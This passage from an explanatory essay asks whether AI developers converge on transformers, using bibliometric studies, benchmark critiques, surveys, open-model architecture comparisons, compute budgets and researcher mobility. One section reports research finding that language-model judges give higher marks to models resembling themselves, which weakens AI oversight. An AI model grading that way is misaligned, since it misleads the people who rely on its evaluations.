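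This lock-in weakens when improvements to A become hard to find, because a team then gives up less by leaving it. Arthur also assumed that nobody owned the technologies. A rich company might accept years of poor results from B if it expected to keep the eventual benefit, though that depends on how long it could stop rivals from copying the result.

### Is the evidence about rival paradigms sparse or abundant?

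Developers have trained transformers at many sizes, and the models' error has fallen along a predictable curve. This gives us plenty of evidence that transformers work, but it can't show how well a rival would have worked with the same money and attention. In Zollman's simulations, the missing evidence is always about the option that people have abandoned. Arthur's adopters could likewise collect data on A forever without learning what B might have become.

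Whether it is better for AI developers to pursue the same approach therefore depends on how fairly the alternatives have been tested. If several alternatives have lost in serious large-scale trials, the developers resemble the 800 searchers whose clues point clearly to one box, and the field loses little when they agree. If the alternatives have had only small trials with immature tools, the developers are closer to the original eight, and a few teams working on something else could be worth more to the field than to the companies that would have to pay for them.

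## Has AI research become less diverse?

Bibliometric studies, which count and classify a field's papers, give a rough idea of how much attention alternatives to transformers receive. The variety of published AI research stopped growing around 2017, companies publish on a narrower range of subjects than universities, and nearly one in five papers at five leading conferences is now about language models. These findings are consistent with herding, but also with researchers having learned what works. Most of them describe the subjects researchers study rather than the methods they use.

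### How a diversity index works

A diversity index turns the spread of papers over topics into one number. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i. H is zero if every paper is on the same topic, and it rises as papers spread out across topics. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally popular topics that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret than H.

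Entropy ignores how different the topics are. The Rao-Stirling index multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by each other and by the distance between them, then adds up the results. Two topics are close if they often occur in the same papers.

| Field with four topics (illustration) | Entropy | Equivalent number of equal topics | Rao-Stirling index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each, topics unrelated (distance 1) | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
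| 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, topics unrelated | 0.94 | 2.6 | 0.48 |
| 25% each, topics much alike (distance 0.2) | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.15 |

A field split evenly between four ways of adjusting attention would belong in the last row. A third measure, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up the distances between topics and ignores their shares, so it gives the first two fields the same score. By that measure, a field can look diverse even when nearly everyone works on one topic, as long as a few people work on very different ones.

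### The plateau after 2017

Klinger and colleagues applied all three measures to arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They downloaded its 1.84 million articles up to August 2020 and started with the roughly 89,000 that carried one of four AI labels. They then added papers from other fields that used the same vocabulary unusually often. Using a topic model, an algorithm that groups words by how they occur together, they identified 750 topics in the abstracts. They discarded 193 topics that appeared in more than a tenth of the papers, most of them stock academic phrases.

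Entropy and the Rao-Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. The researchers repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI, a different topic model, and an equal number of papers from each year. They needed the last check because 60% of their AI papers date from after 2018, and a model that learns its topics mainly from recent papers may describe older ones poorly. The plateau generally remained, and some versions showed a decline.

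The evidence that diversity has plateaued is stronger than the evidence that it has narrowed. The curves show each measure relative to its own average, which gives the direction of change but little sense of its size. Shares can also mislead in a growing field, as Klinger and colleagues acknowledge. If 100 people keep working on a method while the field grows tenfold, the method's share falls by 90% even though the same number of people work on it.

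A bigger difficulty is that topics mix subjects with methods. A transformer that reads chest scans and one that reads contracts fall under different topics, although they use the same method. The filter that removes common topics may also hide convergence. If nearly every paper mentions neural networks, the filter could remove a topic made up of those words along with the stock phrases. The index could therefore stay level while methods became more alike.

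The mix of topics is more direct evidence about methods. Topics in computer vision and language grew quickly. Topics typical of arXiv's "artificial intelligence" category, which leans towards symbolic methods (explicit rules and logic), became less common, and statistical methods outside deep learning declined slightly.

### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues compared papers published after 2015 that had a company author with those that did not, drawing 30 samples of 1,000 papers from each group. The company papers were less diverse on every measure.

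The gap is less clear when individual organisations are compared. The researchers compared 188 organisations over 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how much each published. Companies again tended to be narrower on entropy and the Rao-Stirling index, but the gap was more than twice its standard error in only three of twelve versions of the calculation. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain.

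Diversity within organisations tended to rise slightly over those three years, although the trend was rarely distinguishable from zero. Klinger and colleagues point out that diversity across the field can stagnate even while each organisation broadens, if they all broaden into the same subjects. One would expect this pattern if developers each ran a varied research portfolio but explored the same subjects as one another.

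In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) later found a similar gap in a different collection, about 9,250 papers from Papers with Code, a website that links research papers to their software. About 80% came from purely academic teams, 5% from purely industrial ones and the rest from mixed teams. Larger groups cover more topics by chance, so Houssard repeatedly drew samples the size of the smallest group before calculating entropy. Academic papers covered a wider range of topics in all four areas studied, and papers with an industrial author combined topics in more conventional ways. The mixed teams resembled the industrial ones.

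Houssard takes this to mean that one industry author is enough to pull a team towards industry's interests. But companies may choose academic partners who already work on what interests them, and comparing groups cannot separate the two explanations. The comparison also does not show that academics as a whole are becoming more like companies, because purely academic teams still made up most of the sample and behaved differently.

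### Who can afford to take part

Universities may also have less influence over the field's direction because they cannot afford the computing power. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to see how deep learning had changed who published. They dated deep learning's rise to 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

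To estimate what would have happened without deep learning, they used a synthetic control, a combination of conferences outside AI weighted so that their record before 2012 matches that of the AI conferences. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of deep learning.

| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate without deep learning |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44 |
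| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The firms averaged only 23 papers a year across all the conferences, so their gain is very large. Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of the gap to unequal access to computing, which they call the "compute divide". The text of the papers supports this, since large firms published more on deep learning than either elite or other universities did. The estimate would still include the effect of anything else that affected AI conferences but not the others after 2012, such as a surge in commercial demand.

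These counts measure who publishes, and a field could lose some of its universities without losing any ideas. But Klinger and colleagues found that some smaller universities outside the United States had broader research profiles than elite American universities. If deep learning has crowded out universities like these, the compute divide would also narrow the research, though neither study tests this.

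Ahmed and Wahed studied industry's influence again in 2023, with Neil Thompson. According to Houssard's summary, they found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went straight into industry and that companies had built all ten of the largest models. This is good evidence that industry employs much of the talent, but it doesn't show what those people work on. There appears to be no reliable count of the share of doctoral students or new hires who work on transformers or language models, so papers have to serve as a proxy.

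### How many papers are about language models?

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. They used software to extract keywords, mainly from titles and authors' keyword lists. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", compared with 3,720 of the 19,800 papers in 2025.

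| Keyword | Papers in 2023 | Papers in 2025 | Share of 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (any phrase containing it) | 944 | 3,720 | 18.8% |
| Diffusion model (used mainly to generate images and video) | 757 | 2,101 | 10.6% |
| State space model (a rival to the transformer) | 3 | 42 | 0.2% |
| World model | 4 | 40 | 0.2% |

The other 81% of papers do not all explore alternatives, since many apply transformers to images or other data without mentioning language models. The keyword "transformer" is also a poor measure of how widely the design is used, because authors may stop listing a method once everyone assumes it. Use of the keyword grew only modestly over these years, but that is not a convincing sign that researchers were losing interest in the design.

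The size of the gap also depends on how language model papers are defined. Only 1,296 papers in 2025, or 6.5% of the total, carried the single label "large language models". By this narrow count, language model papers outnumber those on state space models by 31 to 1, compared with 89 to 1 by the broad count. State space models attract very little published work by either measure, although the number of papers on them nearly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025.

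Growth from so small a base often fades. Khanbayov and Kurban devised a set of signs that a topic is about to surge and applied them to topics as they stood in 2022. Of the 71 topics that met the criteria, only 19 had at least tripled by 2025, though that was twice the rate among all the topics they followed.

Reinforcement learning papers rose from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so the field's share of papers barely moved, from 5.6% to 6.1%. Language models took most of the attention in relative terms, but many other subjects continued to grow, and the number of papers outside language models roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025.

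Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, counted 16,193 language-model papers at 77 computer science conferences from 2019 to 2024, so the topic has spread well beyond AI conferences. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences. It reports growth in work on safety, AI agents and reasoning that combines text with images, while machine translation and graph-based methods levelled off. Much of this growth extends the current paradigm to new tasks.

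Researchers' movement between conferences complicates all such counts. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that active language researchers published about 80% of their papers at specialist language conferences between 2015 and 2020, but only 63% by 2025. The share going to general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31%. Some of the growth in language-model papers at general conferences therefore comes from people who were already studying language. The move still matters for diversity, because two communities that once judged work separately now share reviewers and standards.

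Text-based measures can also overstate convergence. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of pairs of papers across several sciences. Topic diversity in physics and mathematics barely changed after 2022, while computer science was converging on deep learning and generative AI. Health and life sciences appeared to narrow sharply, but much of the similarity came from standard passages that biomedical papers share rather than from their topics.

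### Do benchmarks make everyone converge?

Benchmarking may itself push AI researchers toward similar approaches. A benchmark combines a task, a fixed dataset, a scoring method and a public ranking. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), this became the norm in AI largely because DARPA, the US military's research agency, had the authority and money to impose it on the projects it funded. Benchmarking helped move the field from symbolic AI to machine learning.

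Koch and Peterson argued in 2024 that benchmarking has produced an "epistemic monoculture", in which researchers pursue a few easily measured goals at the expense of others. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their case. Several families of methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, declined quickly after the deep learning boom of about 2014. Koch and Peterson attributed this partly to benchmarking. More data and computing power reliably raise a deep learning model's score, so benchmarks that reward the highest score favour deep learning over other methods. When publication in a prestigious venue depends on a record score, they wrote, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

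Scores can also be a poor guide to which method is better. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should judge work by its ideas, cites evidence that rankings often depend on which test set researchers use. Changing the random numbers that start a training run can alter the score by more than the reported improvement. Standard tests also tend to leave out resources such as energy, so a method that learned nearly as much with a tenth of the energy would not rank first.

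Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, describe the commercial side of this pressure. Topping a leaderboard brings press coverage, investment, recruits and customers, so exploring anything else hurts a developer's finances and reputation. They argue this but do not measure the effect. They are concerned that developers focus on single models rather than teams of models, but the same incentive would also discourage work on new architectures.

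Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, gave the opposite view in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He said that deep learning once carried a stigma, and that the field might have taken many more years to accept it without striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood. On this account, ImageNet reduced herding by giving researchers a way to show skeptics that an unpopular method worked.

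Wilson's history and Koch and Peterson's complaint are compatible. A shared test helps an outsider that can already win on it, but does little for a method whose strengths it doesn't measure or one that needs years of development before it can compete. Whether benchmarks cause wasteful convergence therefore depends partly on how well their scores measure what people eventually want from AI.

### What researchers say they believe

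If researchers doubted the dominant approach but worked on it anyway, that would be a sign of herding. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) seems at first to show this. The survey, conducted for a report by a panel of 24 researchers, received 475 responses from the AAAI community. About 67% of respondents were mainly academics and 19% worked in corporate research. Roughly 20% were students, and just over half were in North America.

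One survey question asked how likely it was that "scaling up" current AI approaches would achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognition in general. Landymore reported in *Tip the Scales* that 76% of respondents called this "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The survey asked about current approaches in general, but many accounts describe the question more narrowly. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, for example, mentions only language models. A respondent could also answer "unlikely" while expecting transformers to be an essential part of AGI, if she thought scaling alone would not be enough.

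Respondents also chose which themes to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, so the 76% may describe only the people who chose the AGI questions. If 31% of respondents answered those too, the sceptics would number about 112, or 24% of the whole sample. Nearly 62% of those who chose the reasoning questions thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasoned at a human level.

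Many respondents may not be trying to build AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of online posts, notes that 77% of those surveyed put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. A researcher who wants a better medical assistant can reasonably study language models while doubting that they lead to AGI.

The survey therefore shows widespread doubt among the academics who answered, but it doesn't show that individuals act against their beliefs, which would require asking the same people about both. Only about 90 respondents worked in corporate research, and few of them could have been choosing projects for a frontier developer. The answers also date from March 2025 or earlier, and opinions may have changed since then, as several generations of models have come out.

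### What a topic count cannot settle

Even a perfect count of papers would not show why researchers had converged. Singer and Garzino Demo recall the long dispute over stomach ulcers. Early studies favoured excess acid as the cause, and in 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on bacteria almost stopped, but a few people continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible. A count of ulcer papers in 1970 would have shown strong agreement on acid, whether or not acid was the cause.

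Klinger and colleagues suggest that some of the diversity in AI research may be due to inertia, if academics keep using older methods because they lack the skills or equipment for better ones. A fall in diversity could then be progress. Papers seldom show whether a method lost a fair comparison or was never fairly compared.

Diversity is even harder to assess among the frontier developers, because much of their research is never published. The arXiv data end before Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek existed. In Houssard's sample, only 4.7% of industrial papers reached full publication, compared with 23.2% of academic ones, so counts that rely on journals and conferences miss much of companies' public work. Klinger and colleagues expected the research that companies withhold to be mostly applied, which would make their full portfolios narrower than their papers suggest. But none of these counts would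 include alternatives to the transformer that a company tried privately and did not publish.

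## How different are the leading developers from one another?

Papers leave out much of what companies do, but a company's released models show which ideas it chose to use in a full training run. Several developers publish their models' weights with a technical report, so outsiders can compare the designs part by part. These models share the same main components and differ mostly in how they make attention more efficient.

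### The parts that open models share

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 with models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 and remarked on "how structurally similar these models still are". One large change since GPT-2 is the spread of mixture of experts. The five recent models below, all from different companies, use it. Their sizes are given in parameters, another name for weights.

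| Model and developer | Total parameters | Active for each token | Attention design |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3%) | Compressed, partly sparse |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 744 billion | 40 billion (5%) | Latent and sparse |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (4%) | Linear, with latent attention in about every fourth layer |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | 125 billion | 6 billion (5%) | Grouped-query, sparse and linear |
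| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 816 billion | 42 billion (5%) | Grouped-query with sliding windows |

The models differ more than twentyfold in size, but each activates 3% to 5% of its weights per token. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 in one main line of design. They differ in details, such as how they balance work among the experts and whether some experts handle every token.

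The attention designs in the last column all save memory or computing. For every earlier token, a model stores a key, which it compares with the current token, and a value, which it passes on if the match is good. This store grows with the text and can fill the chips' memory. In grouped-query attention, several parallel calculations share one set of keys and values. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores a compressed version of them. Sparse attention uses an index that takes little computing to select the tokens worth comparing, while a sliding window covers only the most recent ones. Linear attention condenses all the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, so the model cannot look up individual tokens.

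In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counted the attention designs in 138 model releases. Grouped-query attention and its close relatives appeared in 96 and latent attention in 36, together 96% of the total. Thirty-one models, most of them also in those two groups, mix attention with layers that carry a running summary. Only one model, xLSTM 7B, had no attention. Raschka chose the models and counted each release separately, so companies with many releases, such as Alibaba, have more weight in the totals.

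Developers also largely agree on how to represent word order. Attention treats the earlier tokens as an unordered set unless something marks their positions. The usual method is now rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle based on each token's position. Kimi K3 is a partial exception. Its latent-attention layers have no position encoding, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its linear layers read the tokens in sequence, which presumably supplies the order.

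Raschka's count includes at least one model from each of the six frontier developers named at the start except Anthropic. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open combine grouped-query attention with sliding windows. xAI's Grok 2.5 also uses grouped-query attention, and DeepSeek's latest models use the company's own compressed designs.

### Where the designs part

In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), Tan, Shen and colleagues at Alibaba drew a different conclusion from similar evidence. They examined 59 releases from 14 model families up to September 2026 and found that attention designs were diversifying rather than converging. Developers increasingly combine several kinds of attention at different depths of one network. But in the 11 high-performing open models they looked at, explicit lookup of earlier tokens continued to play a role. Developers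 disagree about how much a model should look up and how efficiently, but nearly all of them keep the lookup.

They also differ in how layers pass on their results. A standard transformer adds each layer's output to a running total that goes to the next layer. DeepSeek widened that total into several parallel streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that free mixing between the streams often made training unstable, so the researchers put mathematical limits on it. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, layers retrieve selectively from earlier layers instead of adding everything together, according to the release announcement (Kimi, 2026). The two companies are separate searchers at this level because they found different solutions to the same problem.

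*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that departs further from the usual layout. Its 40 layers are split into an encoder and a decoder, and most of a prompt can skip the full decoder calculation. The model activates 8 billion parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one. It also has a separate memory module with 196 billion parameters, but uses only a few of them at a time. DeepSeek's researchers still classify the model as a transformer.

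Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, has published some of the tests behind its choice of attention mechanism. *GLM-5* (2026), which its researchers wrote with colleagues at Tsinghua University, describes how they took a 9-billion-parameter model, replaced the attention in half of its layers with forms that need less computation, and trained it on another 190 billion tokens. They then measured how well each version found information in long texts.

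| Version | Score on a retrieval test with 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Original, full attention | 75.3 |
| Sliding windows in layers chosen by a search | 69.6 |
| Simplified linear attention | 67.0 |
| Standard linear attention | 64.0 |
| Sliding windows in every second layer | 44.9 |

In a separate test on another model, DeepSeek's sparse attention lost only 0.35 points at the same length, and Zhipu adopted it. This was not herding, because Zhipu acted on its own evidence. However, the comparison favoured designs close to the original, since every candidate had to work inside a network already trained with full attention. It does not show how a linear design would have done if the team had trained it from scratch.

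The same report illustrates a less obvious source of bias. In Zhipu's experiments, latent attention at first did worse than grouped-query attention. The team changed its optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight adjustments, until the two performed equally well. That was good engineering, but researchers may be less patient with a method that nobody at a leading company uses. A fair test of an unfamiliar design would include the same effort to fix its problems.

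Outsiders can't check any of this for the strongest closed models. Kimi K3's developers named Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as stronger than their own model, but neither company has published its model's architecture. The open models that closed developers release are only a partial guide, because a company can keep its best ideas for the models it sells.

The performance gap between open and closed models gives a little indirect evidence of how much their designs differ. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models by about three to six months. A secret design that was many times more efficient would probably have opened a wider gap. But the estimate is the company's own, and open developers may have narrowed the gap by learning from closed models' outputs. A moderate secret advantage remains quite possible.

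### The same stages, arranged differently

The developers also train their models in much the same order, starting with pretraining, then worked examples, then reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens. In 2026, Zhipu used 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro and 45 trillion for V4.1-Flash, which was also trained on images.

The leading developers' recipes differ most in how they combine skills, which is difficult because training a model on one kind of task can damage its performance on another. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate V4 specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use. It then merged them by distillation, training one model to imitate the specialists. During this training, the merged model writes its own answers, and its predictions are moved closer to those the specialists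 would have made.

Zhipu put a single model through three rounds of reinforcement learning, first on reasoning, then on tasks that involve many actions, and finally on general use. It used distillation throughout to keep the model from losing earlier skills. Moonshot used a joint reinforcement learning stage for Kimi K2. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot trained K2's successor across general, coding and agent tasks at several levels of reasoning effort.

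These are real experiments in method, and a company could learn from a rival's choice. But all three developers are working on the same problem of how to get more skills out of a pretrained transformer. By the time of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their training after pretraining "introduces no algorithmic innovation". They had put their effort into data, using automated systems to create tasks and the simulated environments in which a model attempts them.

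Companies describe their algorithms in much more detail than their data, so technical reports could make developers look more alike than they are. Two developers with the same published recipe might train on very different tasks, though both would still depend on the same paradigm.

### Separate bets or separate products?

The companies' strategies appear to differ more than their models do. One test of a strategic difference is whether the developer's work would still be valuable if transformers, trained in the usual way, stopped improving. If it would, the developer has made a separate research bet. Otherwise, the difference lies in its products, resources or market position.

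Google DeepMind has the best claim to a distinct research direction. Besides language, it works on protein structure, robotics and games, and it builds world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. World models might keep improving even if language models stalled. They differ from language models in what they learn, but not necessarily in architecture, since a world model can also be a transformer. Google does not disclose how much computing its work outside language models receives, so that work could be a large or small share of its research budget.

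Anthropic's emphasis on code is mainly a choice of customers and training tasks, and it isn't unusual. Zhipu gave priority to code and reasoning early in GLM-5's pretraining, and Moonshot put coding ahead of other uses in its announcement of Kimi K3. All of these companies will benefit if coding skill transfers to other work, and all will be affected if reinforcement learning on code reaches a limit.

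xAI is known for building very large computing clusters. A cluster can run any method, so its size is a resource rather than an idea. Nor does the owner have to be the one who uses it. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, SpaceX, which owns xAI, now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. The same institute puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure. Large-scale computing is the bet these companies have most clearly in common.

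Meta has changed direction by replacing its Llama models with a new line called Muse, but the change is less visible in the architecture. By Raschka's count, both Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark Open use grouped-query attention and combine local with global layers. Those categories are broad, and Meta may have changed its data and training a great deal, but it stayed within the same paradigm.

Releasing a model's weights is a decision about distribution, and it does not make the model any more or less similar to its rivals. Release affects how easily other companies can study and reuse a method, and it may win customers who want to run a model themselves.

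Hardware can influence which designs run efficiently. Google trains on chips it designs itself, while many rivals buy from Nvidia. Zhipu's researchers noted that DeepSeek had chosen the number of parallel attention calculations in V3 to suit one Nvidia chip. They cut that number by a third and made each calculation wider, because the original setting was a poor fit for other hardware. They also adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms. These are small changes. A chip that ran a very different operation efficiently could support a separate research direction, but Zhipu's seven platforms all run a transformer.

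Moonshot and DeepSeek follow the shared approach with different emphases. Moonshot presents size as a goal and reports that Kimi models were the largest open ones for nine of the twelve months before K3. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek aimed to make long tasks cheap, and it reports that the pretrained version matches V4-Pro with a third of the parameters. Both companies are trying to get more from a given amount of computing, and each could adopt the other's emphasis in its next model.

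A company's size may also affect how much risk it takes. An Epoch AI article suggests that a shortage of computing power pushes developers towards risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while the richest companies may keep to proven recipes because a failed run costs them more. The open models fit this pattern, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have published more unusual designs than OpenAI, Google or Meta. But the richer companies keep more of their work secret, and the pattern might disappear if their main models were public.

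### Do their models make the same mistakes?

If developers train similar networks on similar data, their models might fail on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure for this called CAPA. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

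CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so they would agree 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is 0.42. Zero means the models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

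The researchers tested how such similarity affects the marks one model gives another. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from a difficult 14-subject test, once with multiple-choice options and once without. Nine models then marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The marks rose with the similarity between judge and candidate, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that reflected accuracy, because better models also resemble good judges. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and still statistically significant for all nine.

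One judge model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers could check the answers, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 sets of tasks. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. Variety among developers would therefore be useful, since a model can learn less from another that makes the same predictions.

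Research has found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency using a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models guessing independently and at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. The paper found that errors were substantially more correlated between individually accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or a base architecture.

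Kohli's 2026 test of nine models shows that the overlap has persisted. Because the test used a different task, it does not show whether the overlap has grown since 2025.

Similar research is only one possible cause of shared errors. Many developers train on the same public web pages, which contain the same misconceptions. Some wrong answers are also closer to the truth than others, and *Correlated Errors* acknowledges that its measure treats them all alike. As models improve, they stop making silly mistakes and fail mainly on hard questions with one tempting wrong answer, as good students from different schools might.

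These results are therefore better evidence of similar products than of similar research. The two could become connected, though, because developers use language models to grade answers and label training data. A grader that favours models like itself could make a new model more like the old ones even when the developer was trying something different.

### How varied is the research inside a company?

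Companies' research might be more varied than the models they release. A developer could train one conventional flagship and use most of its computing to test other ideas. In the Epoch AI analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their budgets.

| Company and period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share for the final training of released models |
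|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu), mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they filed before selling shares to the public. For OpenAI, the researchers relied on press reports about its expenses. They then estimated the cost of each final training run from the number of arithmetic operations:

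cost = operations / (chip's peak speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

The pretraining estimates are based on chips running at roughly 15% to 35% of their peak speed and costing $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The results are sensitive to such assumptions. One MiniMax video model could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and without the company's video models, final training's share of its spending falls to about 12%. Even so, final training accounts for a minority of the spending at all three companies.

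The other 90% of OpenAI's budget includes synthetic data, models that the company never released, and what Epoch AI describes as "derisking runs", which test whether the recipe planned for a final run will work at a larger size. A company could spend billions of dollars this way without examining a different paradigm, so the 90% is not a measure of exploration.

The figures show that a rich developer could afford a serious trial of an alternative architecture. All of OpenAI's final training runs together cost about $500 million by this estimate. A full-size run with another architecture would have taken less than a tenth of its research computing in 2024, although preparatory experiments would have required more. Expected returns and risk are therefore more likely than a lack of money to explain why a company of that size would not try.

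Companies' publications about their internal tests mostly cover parts of a transformer, and at that level their research is varied. Zhipu compared four forms of attention that need less compute before settling on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's researchers described the memory module and the new connections between layers in separate papers before building them into V4.1-Flash.

How much the field explores also depends on whether companies test different things. Suppose there are ten alternatives to the transformer, and six developers each try five of them on a small scale. If each company picks its five at random, the chance that all six miss a particular alternative is one in 64, so the field probably tests all ten. If they all pick the same five because those have the best-known papers, the other five go untested. Each company's portfolio is equally varied in both cases. Klinger and colleagues'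 study of published research contains a hint of the second pattern.

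## How do methods spread between rival developers?

Two companies that choose their projects separately can still choose the same ones if the same information reaches both. Economists use "spillover" for the benefit that one firm's research brings to another firm that did not pay for it. AI developers learn from one another's papers and downloadable models, from employees who change jobs, and from one another's products, which they can query and imitate. Epoch AI also mentions gossip among researchers, which may matter a good deal but leaves almost no record.

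### Researchers who change employers

Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, distinguishes information from know-how. A paper can convey a finished idea, but the skill of making it work comes from experience and spreads most effectively when the people who have it move between companies. In AI, a page may be enough to describe a new form of attention, but learning which warning signs to ignore during an expensive training run takes years.

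Californian law makes it easy for such people to move. Employers often ask staff to sign non-compete clauses, which bar them from joining or starting a competing business for some time after they leave. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids almost all of these clauses, whereas Massachusetts enforced them. Gilson compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district outside Boston. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs often and took their know-how with them, and its firms thrived while those on Route 128 declined. AnnaLee Saxenian, whose history of the two districts Gilson drew on, had attributed Silicon Valley's success to a more open business culture. Gilson argued that the law had helped to create that culture, though California adopted the rule in the nineteenth century for unrelated reasons.

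The two districts differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) uses a cleaner test. Michigan banned non-competes in 1905, but a 1985 reform of its antitrust law repealed the ban, apparently by accident. The paper uses patent records to compare the change in inventors' mobility in Michigan with the change in other states that still did not enforce the clauses, adjusting for upheaval in the car industry. After the repeal, Michigan's inventors became relatively less likely to change employers. The drop was larger among those whose skills were specific to one firm and those who worked in narrow technical fields.

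Marx and colleagues gave the example of a speech recognition scientist, a narrow specialist whose likeliest new employers compete with the old one. Researchers who train very large language models are in a similar position, so California's section 16600 probably matters more to them than to most programmers. The law does not cover DeepSeek in China, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Michigan study also measured only job moves, not which ideas people took with them.

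The evidence about AI developers consists mostly of individual cases. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Sutskever left OpenAI before he started Safe Superintelligence. In 2025 Meta went on what Epoch AI calls a "big hiring spree" for its new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's Muse Spark followed in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, scored 155.3. The recruits may well have brought know-how that helped Meta catch up, but Meta was also spending heavily on computing, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

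Researchers move in both directions between rich and poor companies, as Epoch AI points out, but the rich ones have the advantage of higher pay. Early-career researchers earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

### A lawsuit over secrets

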